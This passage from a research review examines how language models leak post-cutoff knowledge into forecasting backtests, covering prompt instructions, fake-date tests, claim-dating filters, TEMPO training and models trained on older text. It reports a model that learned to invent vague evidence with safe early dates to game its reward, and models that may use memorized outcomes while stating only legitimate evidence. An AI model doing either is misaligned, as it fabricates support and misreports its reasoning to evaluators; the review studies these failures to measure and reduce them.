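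A test on LiveCodeBench keeps the type of task the same. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower on original problems published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but this drop was no longer clear when o4-mini reworded the problems without changing the solutions. A benchmark builder who had only the reworded problems might have concluded that neither model had seen the originals.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues stress that the lack of a drop does not prove that there is no contamination. For further evidence, they took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo2-7B and estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions but only 17.5% of the newly written ones. Exposure to the papers was the same for both types of question, but the model's apparent use of the source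 text differed greatly.

A flat curve for rewritten questions may therefore mean that rewriting stopped the model from recalling the source, in which case the score is close to accurate. Alternatively, some of the inflation may remain, hidden by differences in difficulty.

Another of their experiments allows the two to be compared. They wrote multiple-choice questions about dated news events on Wikipedia and tested three models on the original and reworded versions. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from before to after the cutoff.

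| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | 2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | 2.60 |

Recency should affect the original and reworded questions about equally, because the events and answer options are the same. If rewording also makes older and newer questions harder by the same amount, the last column estimates how much the models gained from recognising the original text, roughly two to four points. GPT-4o mini still did five points worse on later events after the rewording. The remaining gap could come from recency, or from memory of the events that does not depend on the wording.

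## Asking or training models to ignore what came later

When researchers have only old questions and a model that was probably trained on the answers, many add a line to the prompt telling the model not to use information from after the as-of date. More demanding methods check the date of every claim in the answer, train the model to avoid claims that rely on later information, or replace the model with one trained only on older text.

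### Instructions in the prompt

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. In one of its four tasks, the model has to pretend that it is a past date, for example 1 July 2014, and list the notable deep learning papers of that year. The task covers 98 computer science topics, each with its own date, and a list usually has five or six papers.

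A program then searched Google for each listed title and discarded papers that do not exist. For the others, it looked for the earliest publication date in arXiv, the ACM Digital Library and other academic search engines, and counted a paper as leaked if that date was on or after the pretended date. If the program misses a preprint posted before the pretended date, it can wrongly count the paper as leaked.

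In another task, the model forecasts the share price of a large technology company a year ahead. Liu and colleagues used only prices that the model could recall when asked directly. They counted a forecast as leaked if it differed from the true price by less than 3% of the starting price.

| Task | Model | Given only the date | Told to use nothing later | Asked to check its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
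| Papers | GPT-4o | 82.0% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| Papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.2% | 80.5% | 40.3% |
| Papers | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 77.3% | 38.5% |
| Share prices | GPT-4o | 86.6% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Share prices | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 43.9% | 26.0% |
| Share prices | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |

The figures for papers all match fractions with a denominator of 98 or less, so they are probably the share of lists with at least one late paper. That share is higher than the share of individual papers that are late. If each of five papers has an independent 29% chance of being late, 82% of lists will contain a late one. Even a 29% rate would be far too high for a backtest, and the instruction did not help. A model may be unable to comply because it does not remember the month a paper appeared.

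With share prices, the instruction greatly reduced leakage. Some of the remaining leaks may be luck. If forecasts made without knowledge of later prices missed with a standard deviation of 35% of the starting price, about 7% would land within the 3% band by chance. Part of GPT-4o's improvement may come from worse forecasts, because their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 dollars to 491. Gemini's distance hardly changed, so its improvement is more convincing.

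The third task asks for the exact date of an unforeseeable event, such as a disaster, that happened after the pretended date. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o gave the correct date in 38.0% of cases when the event was a week after the pretended date, 9.5% when it was a month after and 3.5% when it was a year after. Gemini's figures were 97.7%, 94.4% and 71.7%. The questions reveal that the event happened, so a model can comply only by declining to answer. Some of the pretended dates may also be wrong, because the published example asks about the Costa Concordia shipwreck as of 28 January 2012, two weeks after it happened.

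For the last task, models wrote facts about a topic, and Liu and colleagues compared those facts with an old and a current version of the topic's Wikipedia article. Between 10% and 23% of answers leaked later information, depending on the model and prompt. This method can wrongly count a fact as leaked, because the fact may have been public for years before anyone added it to the article.

### Events that nobody could have predicted

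A correct forecast is weak evidence of leakage if a good forecaster could have made it. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) therefore chose events that they assumed nobody could have predicted. They gave Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. They also instructed it to consider only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, still appeared in 6.8% of the answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction.

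Leakage can also be less obvious. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the model's predictions for 2020, but in only 2.2% of those it made for 2019 from calls a year earlier. A single mention of pandemic risk doesn't prove leakage, since a cautious analyst might have listed one in 2019.

Their other test used elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. The model received biographies of the two leading candidates and instructions to name the likelier winner using only information from before election day. In races decided by 0.5% to 2%, it was right 70–80% of the time, although predictions for such close races should be right only about half the time. This is strong evidence of leakage if the biographies contained nothing from after the election, since a biography updated later could reveal the winner.

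Hiding names and dates offers limited protection. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from excerpts of earnings calls, the model still identified 70% of the companies. With the dates removed, its guesses of the year correlated with the true year at 0.79.

The version problem also affects economic statistics, because governments publish a first estimate of growth and later revise it. A forecaster at the time had only the first estimate. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for US growth in past quarters. Its answers were best described as a weighted average of the first figure (66%) and the fully revised one (34%).

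Crane and colleagues then told the model to ignore everything after the quarter it was estimating and looked for traces of the next quarter in its answers. They measured how far the next quarter's growth differed from professional forecasters' expectations, since nobody could have known that difference in advance. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, the model's estimate for the current quarter was 0.16 points higher for each percentage point of unexpected growth in the next quarter. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right, since the result holds only after controlling for recent and expected growth and disappears when they use all the years from 1960 to 2024.

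The newest of these studies, *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), comes from the Bank of Russia and does not need an unpredictable event. In one prompt, Eliseev and Seleznev tell the model that today is 15 May 2005, give it the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and ask for the interest rate a year later. They forbid it to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and prohibition but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instructions should give the same range of forecasts for both dates, because it has the same permitted information.

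Eliseev and Seleznev repeated each prompt many times and compared the forecasts for interest rates, inflation and growth. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed. All three models date from 2025, so this is somewhat better evidence about recent models than the other studies provide. A second version, which moves the prohibition up to May 2005 as in an ordinary backtest, also failed.

Failing the test does not prove that a model used later information. Its forecasts might change because it treats 2030 as a different kind of year, or because it mistakes the stated date for the limit on its knowledge. To check the first possibility, Eliseev and Seleznev set the knowledge limit to August 2025, near the models' release, and varied the pretended date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed less than they had between real and fake dates, which makes leakage the more likely explanation.

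One of their examples shows how hard leakage can be to detect. Given an interest rate of 3% in May 2005, Kimi-K2 forecast 5% for May 2006 and justified this with the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s. It predicted a quarter-point rise at each of eight meetings, which is exactly what happened. The forecast may have been a good guess, but a reader can't tell from the explanation whether the model had remembered the answer.

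### Dating every claim in an answer

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* checks what the model writes instead of relying on it to ignore later information. A language model splits the written reasoning into single factual claims and sorts them into nine categories. The method always allows timeless facts and always counts statements of the outcome as leaks. For most other claims, it searches the web for the date the information first became public. If a claim mentions only a year, the method assumes the last day of that year, which catches more leaks but flags some legitimate claims.

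The next step is to measure how much each claim mattered, using its Shapley value. This is the average change in the prediction's score when the claim is added to the prompt, taken over every possible order of adding the claims. The values of all the claims sum to the change in score from adding the whole set.

The leakage rate is the late claims' share of the total weight, ignoring whether a claim helped or hurt:

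leakage rate = Σ |Shapley value| of late claims / Σ |Shapley value| of all claims

Suppose an answer has three claims with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first is late. The leakage rate is then 50%, although only a third of the claims are late. Fifteen claims have 32,768 possible subsets, so the method estimates the values from a sample.

The paper also introduces TimeSPEC, which uses these date checks to filter an answer. One model searches the web with a date filter and writes a draft, then a second model removes late claims. If the second model finds any, the first searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. A final step makes the prediction from the question and the approved claims. The table compares TimeSPEC with simpler methods on 1,942 questions that resolved before all three models' training cutoffs. Each cell gives the leakage rate, then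 the Brier score.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Search improved the forecasts but also increased leakage. For Qwen3.5, it improved the Brier score by 0.049, and TimeSPEC's checks then reversed 0.015 of that gain. The 0.015 can't all be attributed to leaked information, because the checks also remove some legitimate claims.

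Another 827 questions, from ForecastBench, resolved after every model's cutoff, so the models could not remember the outcomes. Without search, the measured leakage was 0.2–0.6%, which suggests that the method produces few false positives. With date-filtered search, it rose to 16.7–18.5%. The late claims must have come from pages that passed the filter, the same weakness that El Lahib and colleagues found in Google and DuckDuckGo. TimeSPEC reduced the rate to 2.7–4.2%.

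Filtering affects scores more on some tasks than on others. Qwen3.5 had to rank five companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic began. A random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The model scored 0.704 with an instruction alone and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. On predicting US Supreme Court decisions, where most of the useful evidence is old, it scored 0.815 with the instruction alone and 0.818 with TimeSPEC.

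### TEMPO's training against late claims

TimeSPEC has to check every new answer. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) instead trains a model to avoid late claims. The model has to list its evidence with a source date for each item, reason from that evidence, and then predict. Deleting facts from the model would not work, since the same fact can be legitimate for a question set in 2023 and a leak for one set in 2021.

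During training, the model answers each question 12 times. If any of the 12 answers contains a late claim, the program rewards every answer for having few of them:

reward = exp(−0.5 × number of late claims)

This gives 1 for a clean answer, 0.61 for one late claim and 0.37 for two, plus small bonuses for clean answers that use their evidence well. The program rewards accurate predictions only when all 12 answers are clean, so a model cannot make up for a leak by predicting well.

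An early version added the two rewards together, and within 50 training steps the model learned to invent vague evidence with safe early dates. In response, Zhang and Stadie separated the rewards and later reduced the reward for answers with fewer than eight pieces of evidence or very short reasoning.

The date check is also lighter than TimeSPEC's. Gemini 3 Flash Preview checks whether the date the model gives is plausible for that type of claim. For example, a company cannot publish its full-year results before the year ends, so an earlier date would be corrected. But the verifier does not search for the claim or check that it is true, so an invented figure with a plausible date passes.

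Zhang and Stadie count claims without a date as clean to avoid penalising a model for leaving the date off a legitimate fact, and they acknowledge that this may undercount leakage. The prompt asks for a date on every item, but training a model to reduce its count of late claims could also teach it to omit late dates. Reporting the number of undated claims before and after training would help show whether this happens.

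They trained two Qwen models separately on three tasks. Each table cell gives the share of dated claims that were late, then the prediction score, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows the untrained models' results on questions whose answers came out after both training cutoffs.

| Model and task | Instruction only | TimeSPEC | TEMPO | Newer questions, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
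| Qwen3-30B, share returns | 5.4%, 0.584 | 1.7%, 0.517 | 2.5%, 0.625 | 0.7%, 0.476 |
| Qwen3-30B, athletes' salaries | 8.1%, 0.607 | 2.6%, 0.638 | 3.7%, 0.658 | 0.6%, 0.454 |
| Qwen3-30B, court decisions | 2.2%, 0.757 | 0.1%, 0.824 | 0.7%, 0.804 | 0.0%, 0.707 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, share returns | 12.7%, 0.690 | 1.5%, 0.590 | 2.4%, 0.630 | 0.2%, 0.497 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, athletes' salaries | 11.9%, 0.558 | 0.7%, 0.656 | 1.7%, 0.631 | 0.4%, 0.549 |
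| Qwen3.5-35B, court decisions | 2.1%, 0.675 | 0.8%, 0.811 | 0.6%, 0.741 | 0.0%, 0.647 |

TEMPO clearly reduces the number of late claims a model writes. TimeSPEC still leaks less in five of the six cases, even though only TEMPO's models were trained against the verifier used to measure leakage. TEMPO's practical advantage is that, after training, it needs one model call per question and no searches, while TimeSPEC needs several calls and about ten searches.

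### Knowledge that a model does not state

All these checks rely on the model's explanation, but a model can use knowledge it doesn't mention. It might remember that a company's shares did well in early 2020, rank that company first and cite only its 2019 revenue. Every claim in the explanation would then be legitimate, even though the prediction was contaminated.

TimeSPEC's final step does not prevent this. The model receives only approved claims, but its memory can still affect what it infers from them. The paper acknowledges that leaked information stays in the model. The Shapley weights also miss this effect when memory improves the prediction without any claims, because they divide up only the difference between the score with all the claims and the score with none. In the table of Brier scores, self-review cut Qwen3.5's leakage from 5.2% to 1.6%, while its Brier score worsened by only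 0.006. The late claims may have contributed little, or the model may have kept using information it no longer mentioned.

Zhang and Stadie do not reply to this objection directly. Their closest response is to measure how much of the listed evidence the reasoning cites. The figure reached 99.3% for Qwen3-30B on share returns, but reasoning can cite all of the evidence even when the answer came from something else.

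One of their own examples shows the problem. Asked in August 2021 what the basketball player Patty Mills would earn, the trained model answered 6 million dollars a year, within 1% of the real contract. It based this on a scoring average of 8.3 points and two championships, but Mills had averaged 10.8 points and won one championship. Zhang and Stadie take the answer as evidence that the model makes good use of older knowledge, but these errors make the stated evidence a poor explanation for such an accurate answer. The accuracy may still have been luck rather than memory, since the untrained model had guessed 11 million.

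They also point out that TEMPO scores higher on the old questions than the untrained models do on the newer ones, and conclude that it makes genuine predictions from legitimate information. But the comparison could equally support the objection, because TEMPO's models would also do better on old questions if they used memorized outcomes without stating them.

The share returns are the hardest case to explain. TEMPO scored 0.625 and 0.630 on rankings for the start of the pandemic, compared with 0.476 and 0.497 for the untrained models on newer questions. If the 100 rankings were independent, luck would typically move such an average by only 0.025. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, which both of TEMPO's authors co-wrote, says that events no forecaster could have anticipated in December 2019 drove the returns of that period, and that a model which ranks these shares well is probably using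 later knowledge. Some of the ranking may have been predictable, for example because weak companies suffer more in any crisis, but the paper's argument gives reason to suspect that TEMPO also used later knowledge.

The training may also cause leakage. All its share questions come from July 2020 to June 2024, after the test period, and the program rewarded the model for predicting their outcomes. The model could have learned which kinds of company did well during the pandemic and applied this to December 2019. Training only on questions from before the test period would avoid this.

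The newer questions also don't closely match the old ones. The old salary questions are all about basketball, while the 26 new ones cover baseball, ice hockey and American football. A better control would use the same mix of subjects in both sets and run the trained models on the newer questions too. Sarkar and Vafa's test on close elections would be better still. If a trained model stated no facts from after the cutoff but still picked the winner 70–80% of the time, the training would only have stopped it from stating later facts, and it would still be using them.

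### Models trained only on older text

The surest remedy is to use a model that was never trained on the later material. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* lists three such projects: Time Machine GPT (2024), ChronoGPT (2025) and DatedGPT (2026). ChronoGPT, by Songrun He and colleagues, is a series of models, each with a knowledge cutoff in a particular year. Sarkar and Vafa also mention StoriesLM, an earlier family of models trained on dated text.

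If the dates are right, a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date cannot remember later outcomes. This is a much stronger guarantee than an explanation that doesn't mention later events, because a model can use a memory without stating it. The training text must not contain later edits, so copies saved before the cutoff are safest, as with the frozen archives for search.

The choice of texts must not depend on later events either. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of financial news that covers only companies that survived. Even if every article predates the cutoff, a model trained on it will be too optimistic about small companies because the ones that failed are missing. Later training stages need the same care because, as Crane and colleagues note, people who help train a model after its cutoff know what has happened since and may pass on some of that knowledge.

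The main obstacle to using these models in benchmarks is their small size. Eliseev and Seleznev write that the ones they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models, which lowers their quality. Training a separate model for every as-of date is also expensive. A benchmark with monthly dates over five years would need 60 models. With one model per year, a question from December would go to a model whose training data ended the previous December, so the model would lack almost a year of information that a forecaster would have been allowed to use.

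Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model on only older text, because they lack its training data and method. Even a developer who retrained a leading model on text up to 2019 would get a different model, with less text to learn from and no examples written by later systems. Its score would be free of leakage but would not show how well the current model forecasts. A model trained only on older text is more useful as a control that shows how predictable an outcome was from that text, though a small model may miss patterns that a larger one would find.
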